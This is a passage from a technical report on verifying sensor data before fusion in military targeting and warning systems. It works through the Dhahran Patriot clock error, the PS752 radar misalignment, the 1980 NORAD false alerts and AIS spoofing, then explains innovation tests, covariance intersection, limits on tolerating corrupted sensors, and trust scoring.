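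These changes address the fourth step of the admission procedure, the search for contradicting records. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new review function has already caught some anomalies. Judging its accuracy would also require knowing how many faulty records it missed and how many sound ones it flagged. The Pentagon could measure this by running the function on old records whose true status it has since established, including the Minab entry as it stood in February. Public maps can also be wrong. A listing can remain after a business closes, and an adversary can list a clinic that doesn't exist, so a mismatch justifies review but not automatic removal.

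The new functions do not correct MIDB. The Yeshiva World reported that Maven cannot by itself correct outdated information in the authoritative databases. If the software flags a building as a probable school and the planner drops it from that day's list, the old classification stays in MIDB until someone changes it, and another planner can pull it up again next year. The outdated classification likewise stayed in MIDB after the analyst's remark in 2019. To prevent a repeat, someone must be assigned to correct the source record for each confirmed anomaly by a deadline, and the correction must reach every system that copied the record.

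## Checking clocks, alignment and messages before data are combined

Live sensor data are usually only seconds old, but they can go wrong in ways that stored records can't. The sensor's clock may drift, its antenna may point somewhere other than where its settings indicate, or a faulty circuit may change the message on the way. Some data also come from ships and aircraft, which may broadcast false positions. Fusion software has to test for these faults before it combines the data, because a weighted average hides disagreements between sensors.

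It is best to check time first, then alignment, then the message, and finally whether the reported position is plausible. A clock error can look like an alignment error. If two radars' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second appears at two positions 25 metres apart. An engineer who hasn't checked the clocks may blame a misaligned antenna and adjust a radar that was pointing the right way.

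### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

When a Patriot radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It sets a search window there, called a range gate, and the radar then processes only what falls inside it.

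The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software converted this count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tenth. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the loss came to about a third of a second:

| Hours since restart | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the search window (metres) |
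|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift is the time error multiplied by the target's speed, so these figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO puts the Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the final shift 575 metres. Both values are far above the 137-metre shift reached after about 20 hours, when the window had moved by 50 percent and, according to Patriot officials, the system could no longer track a Scud.

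A prediction depends on the interval between two times, so an error common to both would cancel out. The window can shift this much only if the software compares a time that contains the full conversion error with one that doesn't. A tester therefore needs to check that every part of the program that uses the clock converts it in the same way.

The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the US project office received their finding that the window shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. US commanders had decided against using such recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so officials could have calculated a limit of 20 hours from the Israeli figure, but they did not. They assumed that other crews didn't run their systems for that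 long. The Army had designed the Patriot to stay at one site for only a few hours, but batteries in the Gulf were guarding fixed sites around the clock.

On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it did not specify a time limit. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it was last restarted no later than about the day of that message. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken at most four and a half minutes a day. The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

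The battery's count of tenths was correct and the error arose in the conversion, so comparing its clock with an accurate one would not have caught this fault. It would have been more revealing to check whether the innovation, the gap between predicted and measured position, grew with running time. That check needs something to track, and a battery may wait days for a Scud, so crews would need simulated targets or passing aircraft. Aircraft are slower, though, so the same time error produces a smaller shift. The Army later ran an endurance test, which does not depend on targets turning up. Such a test must run at least as long as crews might ever leave the system on.

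Network delays can also cause timing errors. If software stamps a radar message with its time of arrival instead of the time of detection, a two-second network delay puts an airliner 500 metres behind its true position. The sensor should therefore apply the time stamp, and the receiver should reject or flag messages whose stamps are in the future or too far in the past.

### Measuring a misaligned sensor

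Registration means aligning sensors to a common position, direction and time reference. Small errors in direction have large effects at long range. For small angles, the sideways displacement is the range multiplied by the angle in radians, and one degree is 0.01745 radians:

displacement = 200 km × 0.01745 = 3.5 km

Registration faults differ in how the error varies from one object to the next, which helps an engineer to tell them apart:

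| Fault | Effect on measured positions |
|---|---|
| Direction wrong by 1 degree | Sideways shift of 350 metres at 20 km and 3.5 km at 200 km |
| Clock wrong by 0.1 seconds | Shift along the line of travel: 25 metres for an airliner, 200 metres for a missile at 2,000 metres per second, none for a parked vehicle |
| Sensor's own position wrong by 50 metres | Every object shifts 50 metres in the same direction |
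| Distance measurement 50 metres too long | Every object appears 50 metres farther from the sensor |

The usual way to estimate these errors is to use objects that two sensors both see. Suppose that engineers have already verified one radar and want to check another. They choose aircraft that both radars are certainly tracking, adjust the measurements to the same moment, and convert them to the same map coordinates. At distances of 50, 100 and 200 kilometres from the suspect radar, they find sideways differences of 0.9, 1.7 and 3.5 kilometres. The angle that fits these differences best, in the sense of leaving the smallest sum of squared errors, is:

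angle = (50 × 0.9 + 100 × 1.7 + 200 × 3.5) / (50² + 100² + 200²) = 915 / 52,500 = 0.0174 radians

This is almost exactly one degree. Correcting for it leaves differences of about 40 metres or less, so a single rotation explains nearly all of the original differences. If a large difference had remained at one distance, the engineers would have looked for a second fault or a wrongly matched aircraft.

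Alignment error is harder to estimate when neither radar is known to be right. If the two radars are close together, comparing them shows how far their directions differ but not which is wrong. If they are far apart, their errors produce different patterns, so engineers can often work out both errors if the sites' surveyed positions are correct. A reference outside both radars, such as a beacon at a surveyed point, lets engineers determine each radar's error separately.

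The method also assumes that the software can tell when two sensors have detected the same object. With an alignment error of one degree, the two positions reported for an aircraft are usually close enough to match. If the error is very large, the software treats them as two unrelated aircraft and never compares them, so a routine that estimates small errors well can miss the largest one.

### Flight PS752 and an error of more than 100 degrees

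On 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US positions in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting a response. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that the crew failed to realign the system with north after the unit moved, so the operator's display showed every target's bearing as 107 degrees too high.

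The airliner was southeast of the unit, towards the airport, at a bearing of 143 degrees. The display put it roughly southwest, at 250 degrees, and showed it heading towards Tehran. The difference between these bearings exactly matches the reported error of 107 degrees. The courses fit less well, because the true course of 309 degrees should have appeared as 56, but the investigators gave the displayed course as 52. Iran's final report in March 2021 put the misalignment at 105 degrees. These differences of a few degrees hardly affect the explanation, because an error of 105 degrees would still make an aircraft 12 kilometres away appear about 19 kilometres from its true position.

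The investigators described four errors in sequence. After the misalignment, the operator's message to the coordination centre about the target did not get through. He then classified the airliner as a threat and fired without the required approval, about 45 seconds after detecting it. According to the defence publisher Janes (2020), the centre might have noticed the alignment error if the message had arrived, because it had cleared the flight for departure.

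The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) tests this account against public and classified information. The forensic team considered a misalignment likely and consistent with the missile system's specifications. It doubted Iran's explanation that the misalignment arose when the crew moved the unit 100 metres shortly before 5 a.m., because such systems do not typically need realignment after so short a move. Transport on a trailer with the power off was a more natural cause, but the team could not confirm that it had happened.

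The team also concluded that the crew should have detected the error and that misalignment alone should not have led to the launch. Misalignment rotates the display, which changes the direction an aircraft seems to come from but not its speed or whether it is climbing. An airliner climbing away from an airport should still have looked different from an incoming cruise missile, though the team did not know how precisely this unit displayed altitude.

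A simple alignment check may have been available, because four other airliners had taken off from the same airport immediately before Flight 752. The team wrote in *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian report, that the misalignment would probably have skewed target directions consistently. Had the unit tracked those four departures, each would have appeared in the southwest while air traffic controllers had it in the southeast. The team argued in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a reposted copy, that this discrepancy should have been obvious to the unit's immediate command, which had very likely dealt with the unit about earlier flights.

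This argument depends on whether the radar was on. Iran said the unit was on standby until 6:07 a.m., about seven minutes before the operator detected Flight 752. If that is true, he had little time to compare anything. The Government of Canada found the claim implausible for a unit on high alert, but had no records from the unit to disprove it. Both governments had a stake in the findings. Iran had denied for three days that a missile was involved, while Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. The evidence for the misalignment is therefore mainly Iran's own account, supported by Canada's judgement that it was technically possible.

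A crew can check alignment after a move without waiting for air traffic. One person aims the system at a landmark whose bearing has been surveyed, and another compares the bearing on the display with the surveyed one. The software can block firing until someone has entered the result. The check catches errors made during set-up but misses those that develop later, so the crew should repeat it against aircraft whose positions they know from another source.

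### The false attack messages of June 1980

A sensor with an accurate clock and correct alignment can still supply a false warning if something changes its message on the way. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Then the Pentagon's command centre received false indications too.

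Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained the cause of the false alerts to their fellow senators in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD continuously sent its command posts a message to confirm that its lines were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A failed chip in the equipment that assembled these messages randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so different command posts received warnings of different attacks.

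Staff recognised the error within minutes. Satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to the command posts, and that data showed no missiles. The numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts' displays disagreed with each other. NORAD could not see what it was transmitting, so when the Strategic Air Command called, NORAD could only say that its own displays showed no launch.

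GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) faulted the insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD's remedies included a checksum, a short number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ.

A parity bit is the simplest version. It records whether the message contains an odd or an even number of ones. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so every false 2 changed one bit. A parity bit covering the whole message catches one false 2 but misses two, because two changes make the count even again. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is stronger. It treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by an agreed divisor using a form of division without carrying, and attaches the remainder. The table shows two missile counts of four bits each, with 1011 as the divisor and three zeros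 added to the message before the division:

| Missile counts | Bits | Number of ones | CRC remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0000 0000 | even | 000 |
| 0 and 2 | 0000 0010 | odd | 110 |
| 2 and 2 | 0010 0010 | even | 100 |

The remainder reveals both errors. About one in eight random changes would still pass with a three-bit remainder, compared with about one in four billion with the 32-bit remainders common today.

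A checksum detects only errors introduced after the sender calculates it and before the receiver tests it. If the faulty equipment had inserted the 2s and then calculated the checksum, the false message would have passed. The computer that analyses the sensor data therefore has to calculate the checksum before any other equipment handles the message. Hart and Goldwater listed parity and a CRC among the completed improvements and described them as extending "end-to-end" checking, which suggests that NORAD already had checks on parts of the route. Like an unsigned hash, a checksum does not stop an attacker, who can recalculate it after altering the message.

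NORAD also replaced the line-test message with one in a different format that contained no missile counts, so a single wrong bit could no longer make a routine test look like an attack. It installed a display of its outgoing messages as well. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

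Senators Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the country had been close to nuclear war, and noted that starting the bombers' engines was a precaution to help them survive an attack. But a GAO witness told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The record supports the senators on the risk of a launch, because an attack would have required many more decisions after the engines were started. However, one aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

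### Test data on the live system

On 9 November 1979, someone inadvertently fed a test scenario into NORAD's live warning computers, which then showed a false picture of a mass attack. A checksum would not have helped, because simulated data have the correct format, pass through the normal equipment and arrive undamaged. If the simulation is good, they also follow the logical pattern that was missing in June 1980.

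NORAD repeated the same basic mistake when it searched for the cause of the 3 June alert. It ran its system in the configuration of that night while the command posts were still connected. On 6 June this reproduced the fault but also caused a second false alert, in which false missiles appeared on the displays and bomber crews started their engines again.

The remedy was a separate $16 million test centre with equivalent computers. GAO concluded that this type of alert should not recur because testing no longer took place on the live system. According to the GAO testimony, the failed chip had cost 46 cents. The summary of that testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* shows that the fixes did not end false reports altogether.

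Running tests on separate computers with no connection to live systems is the strongest protection, because an operator can't then send test data to a live system by mistake. Labeling each record as simulated is weaker, because the label can get lost when the data is converted. Signing test data with a key that live systems reject is safer than labeling it, but only if live systems also reject unsigned data. Otherwise, a test record that lost its signature could be accepted as real.

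Some testing on the live system is unavoidable, since a copy may differ from the original in its wiring, software version or load. For those tests, operators should disconnect the outgoing lines or tell every recipient beforehand. They should also assign someone to confirm afterwards that no simulated tracks remain. An assessor can ask to see the latest confirmation, and should also ask where developers store simulated attacks used for training, because a machine-learning system may need thousands of them in the same format as real ones.

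None of these precautions deals with genuine sensor data that software misinterprets, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. American commanders convened a formal threat assessment four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Two of these arose from faults inside NORAD's computers, and the other two from real objects (a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch).

### Positions that ships and aircraft report about themselves

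Most large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Airliners do the same through ADS-B. Fusion systems use both because they provide the object's identity, which radar alone does not. But the position usually comes from the vehicle's own satellite-navigation receiver, and the receiving station accepts it without verification.

In its report on Flight 752, the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran distinguished dependent surveillance, which relies on the aircraft's cooperation, from non-dependent surveillance, which measures the aircraft's position from reflected radio waves. When the first missile exploded, the aircraft's own signals stopped. Radar still tracked it for more than three minutes, but without the altitude data those signals had supplied.

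Self-reported positions can be false for two reasons. Neither AIS nor ADS-B has built-in authentication of the sender, so someone can broadcast invented messages. False satellite-navigation signals can also cause a real vehicle's receiver to calculate the wrong position, which the vehicle then broadcasts. Both systems use a CRC, but it shows only that the message arrived as the transmitter sent it.

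In June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa and approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. A warning system that relied on AIS alone would have falsely reported a provocation. False navigation signals have since become a routine problem for airlines. In 2024, many aircraft over the eastern Mediterranean received signals that placed them at Beirut's airport.

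The simplest test is to check for impossible movement. If two messages sent a minute apart give positions 10 kilometres apart, the ship would have had to travel at 600 kilometres an hour. Software can also flag ships reported on dry land, or dozens of vehicles reported at the same point. But a patient forger avoids such mistakes. The false track from Odesa followed a route that a warship could have sailed, so only an observation from a source other than AIS could refute it.

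Radar is the usual source of such observations. The software predicts both positions for the same moment and compares the gap with the expected errors. If the radar is typically accurate to 200 metres, a gap of 100 metres means little and a gap of 5 kilometres needs an explanation. The pattern across many objects helps to find it:

- If one ship's reports disagree with the radar and its neighbours' reports agree, the fault probably lies with that ship or with someone using its name.
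- If all reports in an area shift at about the same time, false navigation signals are more likely.
- If every object is off by the same angle as seen from one radar, that radar is probably misaligned.

The software has to compare the AIS and radar positions before fusing them. Suppose an AIS message gives a typical error of 10 metres and the radar's is 200. The variances are 100 and 40,000, so a weighted average would give the AIS position a weight of 40,000 / 40,100, or 99.75 percent. If the AIS position were false, the fused track would follow it almost exactly, and the operator would not see that it conflicted with the radar. When the two positions are too far apart, the software should keep them separate and show the operator the conflict.

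False reports can also corrupt the calibration of a radar that is working properly. Many of the objects that could serve as references for registration are airliners broadcasting their positions. If false signals shift the reported positions sideways by 3.5 kilometres at a range of 200 kilometres, an automatic routine may calculate that the radar is off by one degree and rotate its picture to match. The radar would then appear to confirm the false positions. To prevent this, engineers can limit how far the routine may change a setting without approval, and stop it whenever there are signs of interference.

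Where no radar covers the area, several receivers can locate a ship's transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If a ship reports a position 30 kilometres closer to one receiver than to another, its signal should reach the closer one about 100 microseconds earlier. A different interval means that the transmitter is not where the message places it, whether the sender lied or its navigation receiver was picking up false signals. The method needs well-synchronised clocks, since an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by about 300 metres. Receivers that take their time from satellite navigation may fail during the interference they are meant to detect, so they need a backup clock.

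A missing report is harder to interpret than a false one. A radar echo with no AIS signal may be a smuggler, a warship that has lawfully switched off its transmitter, or a fishing boat too small to need one. An AIS report with no radar echo may be invented, or the ship may be beyond the radar's horizon. The software therefore needs a map of what each sensor can currently detect before it treats a missing report or echo as evidence.

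Rejecting all self-reported data would be a mistake too. Flight 752 was broadcasting correctly until the first missile exploded. Military experts told the Government of Canada's team that the type of Russian identification equipment used on such missile units may be unable to read civilian transponders, because the two use different radio bands. The team could not establish whether this unit had that equipment or whether it was working. Iran said its military coordination centre had the flight's civil radar data, but it has not shown that anyone passed the data to the missile crew.

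## Comparing sensors with one another as their data are combined

A radar that passed its alignment check in the morning can be out of alignment by the afternoon, and an intruder can take over a sensor that used to be reliable. In service, sensors often have to be checked against one another because there is no surveyed landmark to use instead. Fusion software can make this comparison with every measurement. It is fairly easy to find a disagreement but harder to tell which sensor caused it, and impossible if too many sensors are wrong together.

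### The innovation test

A gap of 300 metres between prediction and measurement is alarming from a precise tracking radar and ordinary from a long-range search radar. The software therefore compares each innovation with the error it expects. Suppose that the track's prediction has a typical error of 60 metres on each of two axes and the radar's is 80 metres. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 3,600 + 6,400 = 10,000, so the innovation has a standard error of 100 metres on each axis. A measurement that misses the prediction by 300 metres on one axis and 100 on the other scores:

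score = (300 / 100)² + (100 / 100)² = 9 + 1 = 10

Engineers call this score the normalised innovation squared. If the errors on the two axes are correlated, the software uses the full covariance matrix S of the innovation ν, and the score becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν.

If the errors are normally distributed and the stated variances are correct, the score follows a chi-squared distribution. With two axes, a sound measurement scores above x with probability e^(−x/2). Setting this probability to 1 percent gives a threshold of 9.21, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) lists the same value for a 99 percent test. The score of 10 is above the threshold, so the measurement fails the test. A sound measurement would score that high about 0.7 percent of the time.

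Tracking software usually excludes from the track any measurement that fails the test, which engineers call gating. This protects the track from gross errors, but one sound measurement in a hundred also fails. A radar that supplies 10,000 measurements an hour will have about 100 of them rejected even when nothing is wrong, so a single rejection doesn't justify calling a technician.

A failed check also does not identify the cause. The radar may be wrong, the aircraft may have turned sharply, another sensor may have skewed the track, or the software may have matched the measurement to the wrong aircraft.

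One reason a pass can be misleading is that the score depends on the stated error. If the expected standard error had been 200 metres instead of 100, the same miss would have scored 2.5 and passed easily. A sensor whose supplier overstates its error will almost never fail, so an assessor should look for scores that are too low as well as too high.

The other reason is that the track follows the sensor. The earlier filter moves a track 0.8 of the way towards each new measurement and expects innovations of about 22 metres. If the only sensor on the track drifts by a further 10 metres with each measurement, the innovation settles at 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 metres, which is too small to look unusual. After 100 measurements, the track is about a kilometre from the true position.

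### Small faults that persist

A drift or a steady bias is much easier to detect when the suspect sensor's data are compared with a track that the sensor has not influenced. The software can maintain such a track by updating it with data from all the other sensors. This takes some extra computing and requires at least one other sensor that can detect the object.

Suppose that a radar has a steady bias of one standard error, 100 metres, on one axis. A sound radar's score averages 2, or 1 for each axis. The bias adds its own square, (100 / 100)² = 1, so the biased radar averages 3. It still passes about 96 percent of single tests. Over 40 independent comparisons, however, the totals move apart:

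| | Sound radar | Biased radar |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score in one comparison | 2 | 3 |
| Expected total over 40 comparisons | 80 | 120 |
| 99% threshold for the total | 112.3 | 112.3 |

The threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with 80 degrees of freedom, one for each axis in each comparison. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) gives this rule for scores collected over a window of time. Totals vary by chance, so a biased sensor can go undetected even if its expected total is above the threshold. The biased radar's total would exceed the threshold of 112.3 about two times in three. With 80 comparisons, the chance of detection rises to around 92 percent.

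Squaring the innovations discards their signs, which are the most useful clue to a bias. If the software averages the 40 innovations with their signs, chance errors largely cancel and the average has a standard error of 100 / √40 = 16 metres. A 100-metre bias is then more than six standard errors from zero. However, the software has to average in coordinates where the fault produces a constant error. A misaligned radar shifts aircraft north of it and aircraft south of it in opposite directions on a map, so those errors could cancel. The errors all have the same sign when they are measured as bearings from the radar.

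Independent comparisons are hard to obtain. If the comparison track is itself 60 metres off, 40 comparisons with it all share that error, and the total can make a working radar look faulty. Comparisons on 40 different aircraft are much better, but they still share any fault in the other sensors. A high total is therefore evidence of a fault somewhere, not proof that a particular radar is at fault. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) attributes an average score above its expected value to either an overconfident estimate or a significant bias. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds overlooked timing errors and correlations to the possible causes.

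Discarding measurements that fail the gate can hide the fault that the total is meant to reveal. Or showed that when software keeps only the measurements that pass a 99 percent gate, the average score of a fault-free sensor on two axes falls only slightly, from 2 to 1.907. For the biased radar, the same calculation gives an average of about 2.63 instead of 3, so its expected total over 40 accepted measurements is about 105. Because that is below the threshold of 112.3, the fault would usually go unnoticed. The tester should total every comparison, including those the gate rejected.

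Choosing the closest match lowers the scores much further. Or calculates that if two measurements fall inside a 95 percent gate and the software takes the nearer one, the expected score is only 0.91. In crowded airspace, scores may therefore be low only because the software had many measurements to choose from.

Some trackers also adjust a sensor's stated error automatically until its scores look right. In 1,200 simulated runs by Or, a tracker that did this without allowing for the gate lowered the assumed measurement variance to about 80 percent of its true value on average. A lower assumed variance narrows the gate, so the tracker rejects valid measurements more often. Correcting for the gate brought the variance back to within about 4 percent of its true value. The simulation had one object and ideal, normally distributed errors, so real trackers may do worse.

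### One report counted twice

All these tests assume that the software knows how far to trust its own track. Double counting undermines that assumption. Suppose that ship A sends a track to ship B, which passes it on to ship C. If A also sends the track to C directly, C receives the same observation twice, under two names. Two copies of a report with a variance of 100 contain exactly as much information as one. Software that treats them as independent calculates:

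false variance = 1 / (1/100 + 1/100) = 50

With ten copies, the reported variance would be 10. The position has not changed, so the track looks better established on the display than it is.

The overconfidence also makes the software misjudge other sensors. Suppose a new, independent sensor with a variance of 100 reports the same object. It should get half the weight, because the existing estimate's true variance is also 100. But the software uses the claimed variance of 10, so the new sensor gets 10 / 110, or 9 percent. The software also underestimates how much the sensor and the estimate will disagree, so a 99 percent test rejects about 5.6 percent of the new sensor's measurements on each axis instead of 1 percent. An engineer who looks only at the rejections would conclude that the new sensor is faulty.

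The best remedy is provenance tracking, in which each measurement keeps its own identifier so that the receiver can discard a second copy without losing information. This works only while the original measurements are still separable. Many networks save bandwidth by sending finished tracks instead, which do not identify the measurements behind them. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists relaying as one cause of hidden correlation, along with overlapping observations, shared starting assumptions and a common model of how objects move. Identifiers do not remove the correlation produced by the last two.

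### Covariance intersection and its price

Covariance intersection is a way to combine two estimates without knowing how strongly their errors are correlated. For estimates a and b with variances A and B, it uses a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1 / P = ω / A + (1 − ω) / B

fused position = P × (ω × a / A + (1 − ω) × b / B)

P is the variance of the result. On several axes, A, B and P become covariance matrices and the divisions become matrix inverses. The software usually picks the ω that makes P smallest. The two weights add up to 1, whereas ordinary fusion of independent estimates would give each a weight of 1. Two copies of one report with a variance of 100 therefore give 1/P = ω/100 + (1 − ω)/100 = 1/100, so the variance stays at 100 for any ω.

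The price is precision. On a single axis, the ω that minimises P always selects the better source and ignores the other. The earlier pair of radars, with variances of 100 and 400, shows when this is worth paying:

| Case | Variance claimed if treated as independent | Actual variance of that result | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one report | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Two radars with independent errors | 80 | 80 | 100 |
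| The same radars, error correlation 0.5 | 80 | 112 | 100 |

When the radars are independent, covariance intersection unnecessarily gives up a fifth of the available precision. It does better when sensors are precise in different directions. If one radar has a variance of 100 square metres east–west and 10,000 north–south, and a second radar has the reverse, covariance intersection with ω at 0.5 yields a variance of about 198 on each axis. A method that assumes the radars are independent would yield 99 if that assumption is correct. The typical error with covariance intersection is therefore 14 metres instead of 10, still far below each radar's 100 metres on its weak axis.

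A cautious track also makes the innovation test more lenient. Combining four independent radars, each with a variance of 100, gives a true variance of 25, but covariance intersection keeps it at 100. If a fifth radar with the same variance misses by 30 metres on one axis, its score should be 900 / (25 + 100) = 7.2, which fails the 99 percent threshold of 6.63 for one axis. With the cautious track, the score is 900 / (100 + 100) = 4.5, and the faulty measurement passes.

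Two recent works make a case for measuring correlation where possible. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) simulated drone tracks with increasingly correlated errors, using 5,000 samples at each level. Fusion that assumed independence grew steadily more overconfident, while covariance intersection did not. But plain averaging of the tracks and their variances was about as cautious as covariance intersection, and a method given the true correlation came closest to the correct error. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the gap between the cautious and the independent result as the loss from not knowing the correlation. A command that records its sensors' errors against reference aircraft can estimate the correlation and avoid part of that loss. Units can also exchange innovations instead of finished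 tracks, an option from *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, since innovations are closer to independent.

Covariance intersection does not protect against a sensor whose stated error is wrong. A radar that is 50 metres off but reports an error of 10 metres would still pull the combined estimate towards its wrong position. The drone simulation did not test this case, because the researchers gave the tracks correct stated errors at every level of correlation.

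### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

If four sensors track an aircraft and two of them place it 5 kilometres from where the other two do, no calculation can settle which pair is right, because the data would look the same whichever pair was corrupted. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows more generally that software can always recover the true state only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupted. It can therefore correct for one corrupted sensor out of three or four, and for two out of five. With only two sensors, it can detect that they disagree but cannot correct the error.

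Their exact condition matters more for a military network than the headline limit. To correct q corrupted sensors, the network needs more than 2q sensors whose readings differ between any two states the system could be in, such as two possible positions of one aircraft. If only 2q sensors differ, an attacker who controls half of them can make those report the second state while the honest half report the first. The data would be identical if the second state were true and the attacker controlled the opposite half, so the network could not tell which state is real.

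The limit therefore applies to each object separately. Fifty radars that all see an aircraft can correct for 24 corrupted ones, but if only two of the fifty see it, one corrupted radar is enough to make its position impossible to determine. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost every system can reach the ceiling of just under half the sensors corrupted, where "almost every" has a mathematical meaning and covers systems whose numbers could take any value. Sensor networks are structured exceptions because a radar in the north has no reading for an aircraft in the far south. A buyer should ask for a map of how many sensors cover each area, not for the total.

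The result rests on four assumptions:

- The software has a correct linear model of how the system moves. An aircraft that manoeuvres unpredictably departs from it.
- The corrupted sensors remain the same throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defended this on the ground that taking over a sensor takes much longer than making an estimate. It fits a hacked or misaligned radar, but not false navigation signals that affect whichever ships enter an area.
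- Honest sensors have no measurement error at all.
- The number of corrupted sensors has a known upper bound. Nobody can observe that number directly, and one fault in shared software may corrupt every sensor that runs it.

Real sensors have measurement errors, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out that these make attacks hard to tell apart from noise. A false shift much smaller than the normal error is nearly invisible in one measurement, but it does little damage at first, and many comparisons can reveal it if it persists. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes noise-free measurements and a fixed set of attacked sensors whose maximum number is known, so these restrictions remain common in the theory.

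Computation is another obstacle, because the best possible method searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain all the data. With five sensors, there are only a handful of combinations to try, but there are more than 100 trillion ways to choose 24 sensors out of 50. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors assumed to be corrupted, though it may correct fewer corrupted sensors than the exhaustive search.

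### How software computes a source trust score

The theory treats every sensor as equally suspect at the start and ignores each sensor's record. A source trust score uses that record. R. Spencer Hallyburton and Miroslav Pajic, engineers at Duke University, developed such a score after studying how trackers decide that an object exists. Trackers commonly keep a "track score", which rises as detections fit the track. In *Bayesian Methods for Trust in Collaborative Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2024), they found the track score "significantly vulnerable to even small numbers of adversaries" in an intelligence setting with several cooperating sources. This is unsurprising, because a corrupted source can invent an object that moves smoothly, so that each false detection fits the track and raises its score.

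In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) present the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE), which also checks whether other sources detect an object when they should. They designed it for networks of vehicles and fixed sensors, such as those in smart cities. MATE repeats four steps with each new set of data.

First, the software predicts each sensor's field of view, so that it doesn't lower its trust in a sensor for missing a car hidden behind a building. In a city, the software has to work out from the sensor data which areas are hidden. For a drone with a camera pointing straight down, it can calculate the field of view from geometry alone. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the focal length is 960 pixels, the camera sees arctan(1,920 / (2 × 960)) = 45 degrees to either side. At a height of 100 metres, that covers the ground up to 100 metres away on each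 side, so the software draws no conclusion when the drone fails to report a truck 150 metres to one side.

Next, the software compares what each source reported with what the source should have seen. No instrument measures trust, so Hallyburton and Pajic call the results pseudomeasurements. Each has a value from 0 (evidence for distrust) to 1 (evidence for trust) and a confidence, also from 0 to 1. If a source with a trust score of 0.9 reports an object, that is strong evidence for the track, and if the source should have seen the object but did not, that is strong evidence against the track. The software also uses the tracks to judge the sources. A source gains trust by reporting tracks that the software already trusts, and loses it by missing them or by reporting tracks that the software distrusts.

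The third step is a Bayesian update. For each source and each track the software keeps two numbers, α for accumulated evidence of trustworthiness and β for evidence against it. They define a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible trust values from 0 to 1, whose mean serves as the score. For a pseudomeasurement with value v and confidence c:

new α = α + c × v

new β = β + c × (1 − v)

trust score = α / (α + β)

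A new source might start with α = β = 1 and a score of 0.5. After five good comparisons, each with a value of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, α is 4.6, β is 1.4 and the score is 0.77. Two bad comparisons with a value of 0.1 lower the score to 0.63. In a later version of the method, the designers can multiply the evidence in bad comparisons so that a source loses trust faster than it gains it. With a multiplier of 3, the same two comparisons would reduce the score to 0.45.

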